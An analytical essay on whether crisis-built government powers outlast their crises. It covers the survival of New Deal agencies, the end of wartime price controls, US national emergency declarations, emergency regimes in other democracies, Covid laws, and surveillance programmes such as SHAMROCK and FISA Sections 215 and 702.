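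*Crises and government* (2018) links currency crises to a larger government after five years and an even larger one after ten. A temporary increase would have shrunk by then. But governments already spending beyond their means are more likely to have a currency crisis, and they may have been growing anyway.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of the state. When the United States ended conscription in 1973 and began paying volunteers enough to enlist, military pay went up while the government's power over young men went down. This is why Higgs cares more about the scope of government authority than about its budget. The economist Warren Samuels objected that Higgs's whole account rests on an ideological picture of law and the economy that misjudges the extent of command and control and neglects other explanations of why government grew. The objection has some merit, because markets also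 need rules that the state makes and enforces, such as property and contract law. How much a crisis extended the state's authority therefore depends partly on which rules one counts. But the objection applies more to Higgs's interpretation than to the spending figures, and it does not apply to the records of agencies.

### The New Deal's 63 agencies

The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression, created many new federal bodies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, tracked all 63 that the government's official manual newly listed for Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936. Sixteen still existed at the end of 2007, including the Social Security Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies electricity to much of the American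 South.

Most of the bodies that ended did so early. Nineteen lasted five years or less, and 34 lasted twelve years or less. Twenty reached the age of fifty. The hazard rate, or the yearly chance that a surviving body would end, was about 6% for the first twelve years and only about 1% after that. Just four more ended between 1966 and 2007. Carpenter and Lewis found a similar pattern among agencies created after 1946, whose hazard rate was well above average for their first 10 to 12 years. Most of the opportunity to reverse a crisis-built institution seems to come in its first decade.

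The averages differ a great deal according to how a body began:

| Feature | Bodies with the feature | Their average life in years | Average life of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by an Act of Congress | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Creation by executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| Sunset clause | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Relief of poverty or unemployment | 8 | 8.1 | 31.3 |

These averages count the 16 survivors only up to 2007, so they understate how long the durable bodies last. The groups also overlap. Roosevelt set up the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to millions of unemployed people, by executive order, so it belongs to both of the short-lived groups. When Boin and colleagues accounted for several characteristics together, neither legal origin nor a sunset clause had a statistically significant effect. Some bodies outlived the end date in their founding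 rules.

Relief agencies were less likely than others to be closed in their first five years or so, and more likely after that. Boin and colleagues think they closed because unemployment ended. The Civilian Conservation Corps, the Works Progress Administration, the National Youth Administration and the Public Works Administration all closed in 1942 or 1943, when war production had created more jobs than there were workers to fill them. An institution that exists only to deal with a crisis can lose its purpose when the crisis ends, but deposit insurance and stock market regulation still had a purpose afterward.

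Boin and colleagues also report that the effect of some features changes with age. Bodies headed by a board or commission were more likely to die than others for about their first six and a half years, and less likely afterwards. Boin and colleagues regard their results as robust because they have 1,854 observations, one for each year of each body's life. But only 47 bodies died, and the models estimate around twenty coefficients from those deaths, so the exact turning points are not very reliable. Lewis, who had 251 deaths, did find that agencies created by statute last longer, and that finding is probably the better guide.

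A Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of the New Deal agencies that were abolished, and Republicans ended about 15%. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, abolished none of the New Deal agencies. By contrast, Lewis found that for agencies created after 1945, a president from the other party raised the risk of termination by about two thirds, and a switch from one party controlling both the presidency and Congress to the other controlling both more than tripled it.

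The two results can be reconciled. Democrats held both Congress and the presidency until January 1947. More than half of the New Deal bodies had gone by then, so Republicans never had a chance to close those, and the ones that remained were older and had clients. Crisis-built bodies may be most vulnerable to a change of government in their early years. If their founders stay in office for long, the most useful or popular ones can get past that stage.

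The National Recovery Administration, one of the most ambitious crisis agencies, set prices, wages and hours across whole industries through its codes. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935, and the agency lasted about two years. The law that authorized the codes had also guaranteed collective bargaining, and that July Congress put this guarantee into a permanent statute, the National Labor Relations Act, which is still in force.

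### What counts as the end of an agency

Estimates of how often agencies die depend heavily on what researchers count. Herbert Kaufman's study, the source of the idea that agencies are nearly immortal, is cited with two different death rates. Lewis reports that 27 of 421 agencies had ended, or 6%, while Boin and colleagues report that 15% of the agencies existing in 1923 had gone by 1973. The figures in Kaufman's book account for the difference. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there in 1973 and 27 were not. The total of 421 also includes 246 agencies that appeared after 1923. None of those could have died, because the study counted only new agencies that still existed in 1973, a sampling bias that Lewis noticed. The right comparison is therefore 27 out of 175, or 15%.

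Even the corrected figure implies an annual death rate of only about 0.3%, less than a tenth of the 3.8% in Lewis's data. Kaufman's agencies were older and sat inside the executive departments. He also counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of officials disappeared, whereas Lewis's count of deaths includes agencies whose work carried on elsewhere.

The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 closed the Bureau of Mines within three months. More than 1,200 employees lost their jobs, and most of the bureau's work stopped. They also closed the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey. Lewis describes both closures as terminations, but only closing the Bureau of Mines ended much of what the government did.

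Lewis writes that when an agency is terminated, its functions usually go to another one. If "usually" means more than half the time, functions end at less than half the rate of agencies, or below 1.9% a year. At 1.9%, about 62% of functions would survive for 25 years, compared with 38% of agencies. So most of the work of post-war agencies may have continued, even though Lewis found that 59% of the agencies had ended by 1997.

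The same adjustment changes the New Deal figures. Of the 47 bodies that Boin and colleagues list as dead, at least seven handed on work that the federal government still does:

- The Federal Housing Administration joined a new housing department in 1965 and still insures mortgages.
- Three agencies in the Department of Homeland Security do the work of the Immigration and Naturalization Service.
- The Soil Conservation Service became the Natural Resources Conservation Service.
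- The Rural Utilities Service replaced the Rural Electrification Administration.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the insurance of savings and loan accounts.
- The Bureau of Land Management issues the grazing permits.
- Federal Prison Industries still sells goods that prisoners make.

Adding these seven to the 16 survivors raises the survival rate from 25% to 37%, or 23 of 63. Lewis's rules would lower it. They count the National Archives as ending in 1949, when it moved into another agency but kept its head, building and staff. Boin and colleagues say the rules would also count the Social Security Administration as terminated. Removing both would leave 14 survivors, or 22%.

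Some of the 63 bodies were also not created in response to the Depression. The Immigration and Naturalization Service was a merger of two older bureaus, and the National Archives and a commission on the boundary between Virginia and the District of Columbia had little to do with the crisis. The survival rate for bodies that did respond to the Depression could be higher or lower than 25%, and judging by the eight relief agencies, it seems to vary a lot with the work a body did.

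### Dismantling the war economy

The clearest American case of reversal followed the Second World War. Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to convert industry to making weapons. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers and stopped civilian car production. The Office of Price Administration set maximum prices and rents and issued ration books for sugar, meat, petrol and tyres. Together the two agencies had the kind of authority Higgs worries about, replacing a large part of the market economy.

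The War Production Board and the Office of Price Administration were both gone within two years of the end of the Second World War. President Truman closed the War Production Board in November 1945 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller Civilian Production Administration. Price controls lasted longer. Congress passed a weakened extension of the price control law in June 1946, but Truman vetoed it and the controls lapsed. Consumer prices rose by almost 6% in July. Congress brought the controls back later that month, but farmers kept their cattle off the market, butchers ran out of meat, and Truman freed meat prices in October. The Republicans won control of Congress in November, and within days Truman ended nearly all controls except those on rent, sugar and rice. An Office of Temporary Controls took over what was left of both agencies and closed in the middle of 1947.

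Removing the controls was easier than most reversals because their goal had an obvious end, they irritated manufacturers, farmers and shoppers every day, and few people's livelihoods depended on them. Rent control, which did have many beneficiaries, lasted longest. Congress moved it to another office in 1947, New York State took over rent control within the state in 1950, and in 2023 New York City still had thousands of apartments under rules that descend from it.

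The income tax, like rent control, outlasted the war. Congress had required employers to withhold tax from wages in 1943, and the wartime income tax, the first to reach most working families, became the ordinary way of paying for the federal government. The government also sold the factories it had built for the war, on terms that affected which companies dominated some industries afterwards. The survival of the tax is close to what Peacock and Wiseman would predict. The earlier end of controls on goods, partly because empty shops made their cost so easy to see, is hard to square with Higgs's claim that hidden costs make controls durable.

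Higgs's stronger point is that people remember. In 1950 Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which let Truman direct materials to military contractors and control prices during the Korean War. Officials could draw on the methods of the 1940s. Richard Nixon had worked for a few months in 1942 as a lawyer on tyre rationing at the Office of Price Administration. In August 1971, as president, he froze wages and prices across the country in peacetime, using a power Congress had granted the year before. Those controls ended in 1974.

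## When emergency powers end and when they stay

When Nixon froze wages and prices in August 1971, he also declared a national emergency to put an extra duty on imports. He dropped the duty that December, but the emergency outlasted even the price controls. An agency needs funding every year, whereas an unused legal power costs nothing to keep and few people notice it.

### The emergencies Congress found in 1973

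The American Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress grants them by statute, and many become available only when the president declares a national emergency. Woodrow Wilson made the first such declaration in 1917, to deal with wartime shipping, and Congress ended it in 1921. In 1952 Truman ended Franklin Roosevelt's two Second World War emergency declarations but kept the one he himself had made in December 1950 about the war in Korea.

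Twenty years later the government was using the Korean declaration to fight in Vietnam. Two senators, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, won approval for a special committee to study how to end it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), the committee found three more declarations in force in 1973. Roosevelt had issued one in March 1933 to close the banks. Nixon had issued the other two, one for a postal strike in 1970 and one for the import duty. Members of Congress seem not to have known about any of them.

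Each declaration activated every standby power in federal law, whatever crisis had prompted it. The committee counted 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency. None of the four declarations had an end date, so each continued until someone ended it, and the oldest had been in force for forty years.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Two years after it became law, the powers that the old declarations had activated went dormant. The Act did not cancel the declarations themselves, because presidents had relied on their constitutional authority to issue them. Agencies usually follow the opposite pattern, with their functions continuing after the organization is gone.

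The Act made new emergencies end after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing them. It also requires the president to name the statutory powers he is using. Congress could end an emergency at any time by *concurrent resolution*, which needed a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature.

That check lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive with a resolution that never goes to the president. In 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. With every member voting, ending an emergency had taken 218 representatives and 51 senators. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a president can keep an emergency in force if 146 representatives or 34 senators vote to sustain the veto.

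*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto "effectively insurmountable", and so far it has been. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

### Ninety-one declarations

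The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, with notes on what became of each. Going by those notes, 47 were in force, 38 had ended and six had no clear status. The earliest still in force is Jimmy Carter's from November 1979, which froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Presidents ended 32 of the 38. Five lapsed, or appear to have lapsed, because nobody renewed them. Congress ended one, the Covid emergency, through a resolution that Joe Biden signed.

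Emergencies last much longer than they used to:

| Date of declaration | Declarations | Ended within ten years | In force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 to January 2001 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| June 2001 to November 2015 | 26 | 4 | 18 |
| December 2017 to January 2026 | 35 | Too early to tell | 23 |

The hazard rate over the first ten years was about 9% a year in the older group and under 2% in the middle group, which is less than half the rate Lewis found for federal agencies. Four of the 18 early endings in the older group were replacements, in which a president revoked one declaration while issuing a broader one. Excluding them leaves 14 of 26 declarations that ended early, still far more than the 4 of 26 in the middle group.

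Whether emergency powers end may depend partly on whether they have an obvious end point, as the wartime price controls did. Ronald Reagan's emergencies over Nicaragua, Panama and apartheid South Africa each targeted a particular government, and George H. W. Bush ended each one after that government had fallen or, in South Africa's case, begun to reform. Later presidents declared emergencies over transnational crime, human rights abuse and corruption, cyberattacks and the illegal drug trade, all problems that will probably never end.

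The count of 38 also overstates how much has ended. Presidents declared six successive emergencies, in 1983, 1984, 1990, twice in 1994 and in 2001, to keep export controls in force when the ordinary statute had expired. Five of the six count as ended, but the controls remain. The sixth emergency also remains, although Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018. An emergency can also continue after its substantive provisions end. In 2014 Barack Obama ended those provisions of a 2003 emergency about Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

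### Routine sanctions and domestic powers

Most of the 47 national emergencies in the United States are foreign sanctions. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president freeze foreigners' assets and block transactions with them after declaring an emergency about a foreign threat. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that presidents have treated the law as a general power to impose sanctions since its enactment, and that Congress has largely acquiesced. The power has become normal without any new statute, though presidents still declare emergencies and issue the yearly notices.

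Domestic emergencies are rarer and matter more for civil liberties. The Brennan Center marks seven declarations as not involving IEEPA. Trump's energy and border emergencies of January 2025 belong with them, which makes nine:

| Emergency | Declared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ships near Cuba | 1996 | In force |
| The attacks of 11 September | 2001 | In force |
| Hurricane Katrina | 2005 | Revoked after two months |
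| Swine flu | 2009 | Apparently lapsed after a year |
| Mexican border | 2019 | Biden ended it in 2021 |
| Covid-19 | 2020 | Congress ended it in 2023 |
| Russian ships in American ports | 2022 | In force |
| Energy supply | 2025 | In force |
| Mexican border | 2025 | In force |

The hurricane and both epidemics visibly ended, and so did the emergencies declared for them. The terrorist threat had no visible end, and presidents of both parties have renewed the 2001 emergency every year for more than two decades, along with a power to call up military reservists.

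A president can also bring an emergency back for political reasons. Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. Ending an emergency is easier than ending the power to declare one, which remains in place. By Goitein's count, a declaration now unlocks 137 statutory provisions, including powers to take over communications facilities and control domestic transport. Diamond notes that nearly a hundred of these require nothing meaningful beyond the declaration. Presidents also attach new measures to old emergencies, as the government did when it used the Korean declaration in Vietnam. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, drew on a 2015 emergency about foreign cyberattacks.

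Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term and eleven by June 2026. In August 2026, the White House issued *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, on a subject over which he had first declared an emergency in 2020. The Spokesman-Review reported that presidents averaged about seven declarations per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025. Biden made eleven in his full term.

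The subjects of emergency declarations have changed, as well as their pace. Goitein argues that every domestic declaration before 2019 responded to a sudden event, and that most of Trump's recent ones were ways to bypass Congress on policy. Diamond's main example is the energy emergency, which Trump extended for a second year in January 2026. Agencies have used it to keep coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews, while the administration has tried to block wind power.

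Diamond also counted executive orders and proclamations that use the word "emergency" but do not rely on IEEPA. Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any other president this century issued in an entire presidency. This measure is crude because it misses emergency powers that agencies use on their own and may include orders that mention an emergency only in passing. But the gap is large, and the Brennan Center's separate list shows a similar pattern.

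The complaint also comes from beyond Trump's usual opponents. In a chapter for a handbook from the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin urges Congress to start limiting them now.

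### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. According to the American Society of International Law, the disputed duties started at 10% for every trading partner and reached 25% for Canadian and Mexican goods and 145% for some goods from China.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The same day, Trump issued an order ending the tariffs but not the emergencies. In March he continued the trade-deficit emergency for another year, so the declaration outlasted the policy it was made for.

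The Court could strike down the tariffs because it was interpreting the limits of a statute, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. It did not need to decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency, which courts often treat as a political question and leave to the president. Lawsuits can therefore stop a use of emergency power without shortening the emergency, and they work badly where a statute requires only a declaration.

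Congress was slower than the Court. Nine days before the ruling, the House passed a resolution to end one of the emergencies behind the tariffs. The resolution went to a Senate committee the next day, according to *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, a page on the legislative tracker Congress Docket. Even if the Senate had passed it, Trump could have vetoed it.

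### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Political scientists have also studied how states of emergency affect the countries that declare them. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode, meaning its democratic attributes declined, under a state of emergency. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), also covered 60 democracies over the same years but put the figure at 59%. Both editions found a higher risk, but the size of the increase evidently depends on the design of the analysis.

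A 75% increase is relative. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, the chance in an emergency year would be 7%, and most emergency years would still pass without erosion.

The first edition compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. The same statistic could arise even if emergencies were only a symptom. Suppose some governments want to weaken democracy and succeed in 12% of years, democracy erodes under the others in 2% of years, and emergencies change neither rate. If governments that want to weaken democracy make up half of those under an emergency and a fifth of the rest, erosion will occur in 7% of emergency years and 4% of other years. Erosion is then 75% more common in emergency years, though emergencies caused none of it. Statistical controls help only if they capture governments' intentions, which are hard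 to measure.

The order of events in particular countries suggests which way the causation runs. Hungary's democracy had been weakening for a decade when Covid arrived, and the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems worldwide, had stopped classing the country as a democracy in its data for 2019. The Covid emergency therefore cannot have started the decline. In Turkey the order is less clear. The government was already putting pressure on journalists and judges before the 2016 state of emergency, but the largest constitutional change came during the emergency and would have been harder to make without it.

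The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey finds a clear link between emergencies and faster democratic erosion. Most of these countries drew attention because their democracies were in trouble, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies do no harm. South Korea is the exception. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. It lasted about six hours. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the legislature demands it. American presidents faced a similar rule until the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision.

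### How four emergencies ended

India's emergency of 1975 to 1977 did more damage than most, but the country reversed more of it than one might expect. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had it declared in June 1975, after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government censored newspapers, jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, postponed elections and rewrote much of the constitution. In January 1977 she called an election, for reasons historians still debate. She lost it in March, and the emergency ended within days.

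The new government repealed the main detention law and amended the constitution in 1978. The amendment allows a national emergency only in cases of war, external aggression or armed rebellion, whereas "internal disturbance" had been enough before. Parliament must approve the emergency within a month by a two-thirds majority and vote again every six months. This is the reverse of the American rule, because continuing an emergency takes a large majority and a simple majority of the lower house can end it. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since. But Gandhi returned to office in 1980, and that year Parliament passed a National Security Act, still in force, that allows up to twelve months' detention without charge.

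France declared a state of emergency on the night of the November 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. It used a 1955 law from the Algerian war, so an institution built for one crisis was available in another sixty years later. Officials could search homes and confine people to a district without a judge's prior approval, and police carried out more than 4,000 such searches. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law put versions of four of its powers into ordinary law: security zones around events, closure of places of worship, restrictions on individuals' movement, and house searches.

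The French versions were narrower. They applied only to preventing terrorism, and a judge had to approve searches in advance. They were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. President Emmanuel Macron had formally ended the emergency, as he had promised.

Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, renewed it seven times and let it lapse in July 2018. By then it had dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree. In April 2017, while the emergency was in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and moved its powers to the president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Days after the emergency lapsed, parliament passed a law that gave the government three more years in which it could dismiss officials and prolong the detention of some suspects.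 Parliament later extended parts of that law. On the Good Authority site, Lührmann and Rooney noted that international observers no longer considered Turkey democratic.

Hungary's parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán power to rule by decree in March 2020, with no end date, as the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes. The government gave up that power in June 2020 and declared a new emergency in November. In May 2022, as the Covid emergency was about to expire, parliament amended the constitution to add war in a neighbouring country as grounds for an emergency. The government declared one over Ukraine the next day, which let it continue ruling by decree, and was still renewing it in 2025.

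A change of government explains part of the difference. In India, people imprisoned during the emergency came to power. In Turkey and Hungary, the governments that had declared the emergencies were still in office when the emergencies ended and could decide what to keep. The New Deal agencies also had time to become established while their founders held power. France does not quite fit because Macron led a new party, but he had been a minister when the emergency began. Attacks also continued while he was writing the new law, so a politician who simply dropped the powers risked being blamed for the next attack.

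### What became of the Covid laws

The pandemic gave many governments the same emergency at almost the same time. In 2020 V-Dem's researchers counted 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during it, partly because leaders often keep emergency provisions after the situation improves. In the rich democracies, most of the powers that restricted daily life did end:

| Measure | How it ended | What outlived it |
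|---|---|---|
| American national emergency, March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 | The standing power to declare another |
| American public health emergency, January 2020 | Lapsed in May 2023 | Legal protection for makers of Covid vaccines and treatments, until the end of 2029 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, March 2020 | Most temporary powers had lapsed by March 2022 | Wider use of video hearings in court, under a 2022 Act |
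| French state of health emergency, March 2020 | Parliament ended the regime from August 2022 | A database of cases and rules on testing travellers, until January 2023 |
| Hungarian Covid emergency, November 2020 | Lapsed in mid-2022 | Rule by decree, under the war emergency |

France made its terrorism powers permanent and dropped its Covid powers within about a year of each other, under the same president. The lockdowns confined everyone, including the voters who would judge him, whereas house searches and movement restrictions fell on a small number of suspects. The burden of wartime price controls was also widespread and visible, which helped to end them. An emergency power seems more likely to last when its burden falls on a few people.

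The sunset clause in the Coronavirus Act makes Britain's record look cleaner than it was. Ministers imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a different law, a public health Act of 1984, which is permanent and has not been repealed. The government can therefore close shops and restrict gatherings again without a new Act, though Parliament must approve the regulations afterwards.

Some remnants of emergency powers are harmless. In 2020 Parliament gave English pubs and cafés a quick way to get permission for tables on the pavement. Customers liked it, and Parliament made it permanent in 2023. This is still normalisation, though few people would call it a loss of liberty.

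### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the fear of permanent emergencies is mostly mistaken. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they dispute the belief that each crisis takes away some civil liberties that are never fully restored, which is Higgs's ratchet applied to rights.

Their argument is partly historical. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, and it came back after the Civil War. The government prosecuted critics of the First World War, but American courts later protected speech more strongly than they had before the war. If the ratchet theory were right and each crisis permanently reduced liberties, Americans should have far fewer than in 1800, but they have more.

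Posner and Vermeule also ask what mechanism would make restrictions easy to adopt in a crisis but hard to drop later. General inertia does not explain this, because it would slow the adoption of restrictions as well as their removal. If frightened voters accept a restriction, calmer voters should be able to repeal it. Posner and Vermeule also do not think a measure's survival proves it was a mistake. A crisis may reveal that the old rules were too lax, and people may keep the new ones because they work. They conclude that judges should not block a reasonable emergency measure merely because it might become permanent.

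The National Emergencies Act makes emergencies easier to start than to end. A president can declare one with a signature and renew it every year, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it if the president objects. This imbalance is an accident of American law since 1983, and South Korea and India have rules that work the other way, so it gives no reason to expect emergency powers to persist everywhere. But where the rules are lopsided, voters who accepted emergency powers out of fear cannot simply repeal them once they are calmer.

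The comparison with 1800 is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show how much liberty there would have been without the crises. Suppose each crisis removes ten units of liberty, the following peace restores eight, and unrelated causes, such as the civil rights movement, add three. Liberty then rises by one unit from crisis to crisis, even though each crisis permanently removes two.

Oren Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that emergencies and ordinary times are not separate periods. As people get used to exceptional powers, they judge new measures against them, so each one looks like a small step. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948. The French law of 2017 fits Gross's account well, because many people who would have opposed its powers in 2014 could welcome them as an improvement on the emergency. The former federal judge Michael McConnell considers only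 the American presidency in *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* (City Journal, 2026). Its subtitle describes executive power as having "only expanded" since 2001, but the tariff ruling was at least one contraction.

Mark Tushnet, another law professor, gave Posner and Vermeule some support in an article on the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. He thinks societies learn from their worst emergency measures and do not repeat them in the same form, so the mistakes governments continue to make are usually new. After 11 September the US government detained hundreds of foreigners, many of them Muslims, but nobody in power seriously proposed interning a whole ethnic group of citizens.

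The evidence supports Posner and Vermeule in rejecting the broad claim that liberty only ever declines. It favours their critics on legal powers, which often remain available after the government has stopped using them and their use has been widely condemned. Internment is the clearest example. Roosevelt's order of February 1942 led to the confinement of more than 100,000 people, and the last of the camps run under it closed in 1946. The order stayed on the books until February 1976, when Gerald Ford proclaimed that its authority had ended with the war. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each survivor, many of whose families had lost the farms and shops they were forced to leave.

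## What became of surveillance systems built in emergencies

Roosevelt's internment order stayed in force after the camps closed, but surveillance can continue without legal authority. During the Second World War, American military censors screened international telegrams. When the war ended, the army arranged to keep receiving copies, and it did so for thirty years, though no statute authorised this.

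### Why surveillance may persist differently

Price controls annoyed shoppers, but people rarely find out that someone has read their messages, so they cannot complain or sue. A legislator who would vote to end a surveillance programme may not know it exists. Suppose a secret programme has a 3% chance each year of becoming public, and legislators close half of the programmes they learn about. It then has a 1.5% chance of being closed each year and a 64% chance of lasting thirty years. At the 3.8% annual closure rate that Lewis's data imply for American federal agencies, its chance of lasting that long would be 31%.

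Secrecy also leaves an agency with few defenders when a programme is exposed. Millions of pensioners will defend a public pension scheme, but few people outside government depend on a secret programme. Such a programme may therefore run undisturbed for decades and then end within months of exposure.

When a law lapses, an intelligence agency still has its cables, computers, analysts and stored messages. The money for them has already been spent, and new uses are cheap to add. Suppose a government spends 100 million on a database of phone records to catch a terrorist cell, and 5 million a year to run it. After the police catch the cell, the database is still worth 3 million a year to tax inspectors and 3 million a year to the immigration service. Neither would have built it or would pay to run it alone, but their combined 6 million exceeds the running cost, so the database survives although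 its original purpose has gone. The spread of a system to uses other than the one that justified it is called *function creep*.

Surveillance systems can still end, because stored data goes out of date, equipment wears out, and some systems work only if the people being watched cooperate.

### From wartime cables to the 1978 Act

In August 1945 army officers asked the main American telegraph companies to keep supplying international telegrams, in a programme code-named SHAMROCK. The companies worried about prosecution. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, reassured two of them in 1947, and his successor did the same in 1949. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was created in 1952 and took over the programme.

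Analysts at first wanted the coded messages of foreign governments. In the 1960s the companies began to supply magnetic tape, which let the NSA's computers search the messages for names, including those of Americans on a watch list. The list included civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. In the programme's last years analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The agency could review only as many as its staff could read, a limit that AI may remove.

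The secretary of defence closed SHAMROCK in May 1975, while a Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating the intelligence agencies. Church had also co-chaired the committee that found the forgotten national emergencies. Records released in 2013 showed that the NSA had put Church himself on its watch list.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The government must now generally persuade a special court that its target is probably a foreign power or an agent of one. The Act restricted intelligence surveillance inside the United States, but it also gave that surveillance a permanent legal basis.

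Despite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect communications without court orders in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and telephone companies again helped. The *New York Times* revealed part of this in December 2005, after four years, whereas the earlier programme had stayed secret for thirty. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and replaced it in 2008 with Section 702 of FISA, which authorised much of the collection. Congress also protected the companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

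### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of October 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for orders to obtain business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court secretly accepted that this power covered bulk telephone records, which showed who called whom, when, and for how long.

Congress had given Section 215 an end date of December 2005 and extended it seven times before June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. Those votes are weak evidence of support for bulk collection, because in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on a classified account of the programme to other members, and many of them voted without knowing about it.

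The programme did not last long once it became public. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* describes how the power then lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. That law left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request those linked to particular targets. Even so, the agency received more than 500 million records in 2017 through requests on about 40 targets. It had no right to some of the records, so in 2018 it began deleting everything collected under the new system, and in early 2019 it stopped collecting. A federal privacy board found that the system had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI new information.

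The rest of Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The Senate passed a 77-day extension the next day, according to the Congressional Record (2020), but the House did not take it up. The law went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before Bush signed the Patriot Act, which still let the FBI obtain some records from transport firms, hotels, storage firms and car-hire companies. An exception also let the government use the expired power in investigations that had begun before the lapse. The Justice Department later acknowledged using the exception "in a limited number of circumstances". When the power lapsed, the digital rights group EFF warned that it might return, as it had in 2015, but Congress has not restored it.

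### How Section 702 lapsed and kept running

Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American telephone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The surveillance court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official documents. The government also collects messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the databases for those messages without a warrant.

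The searches spread well beyond foreign threats. *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, some of them about protesters and donors to a congressional campaign. But function creep can be reversed. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

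Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and supporters won only a ten-day extension (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, EFF, 2026). Another short extension followed on 30 April, which Grayer and Kim, in *FISA*, attributed to deep divisions among Republicans. The next attempt failed partly over an unrelated dispute. Senate Democrats withheld their votes because Trump would not reconsider appointing Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, according to The Star's *A key surveillance law is expiring* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026.

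Collection under Section 702 did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law that created Section 702 keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Companies must still hand over data and are still legally protected when they do. The court upheld similar wording in 2008, after a company resisted an order under a 2007 law that had expired. The Brennan Center for Justice calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

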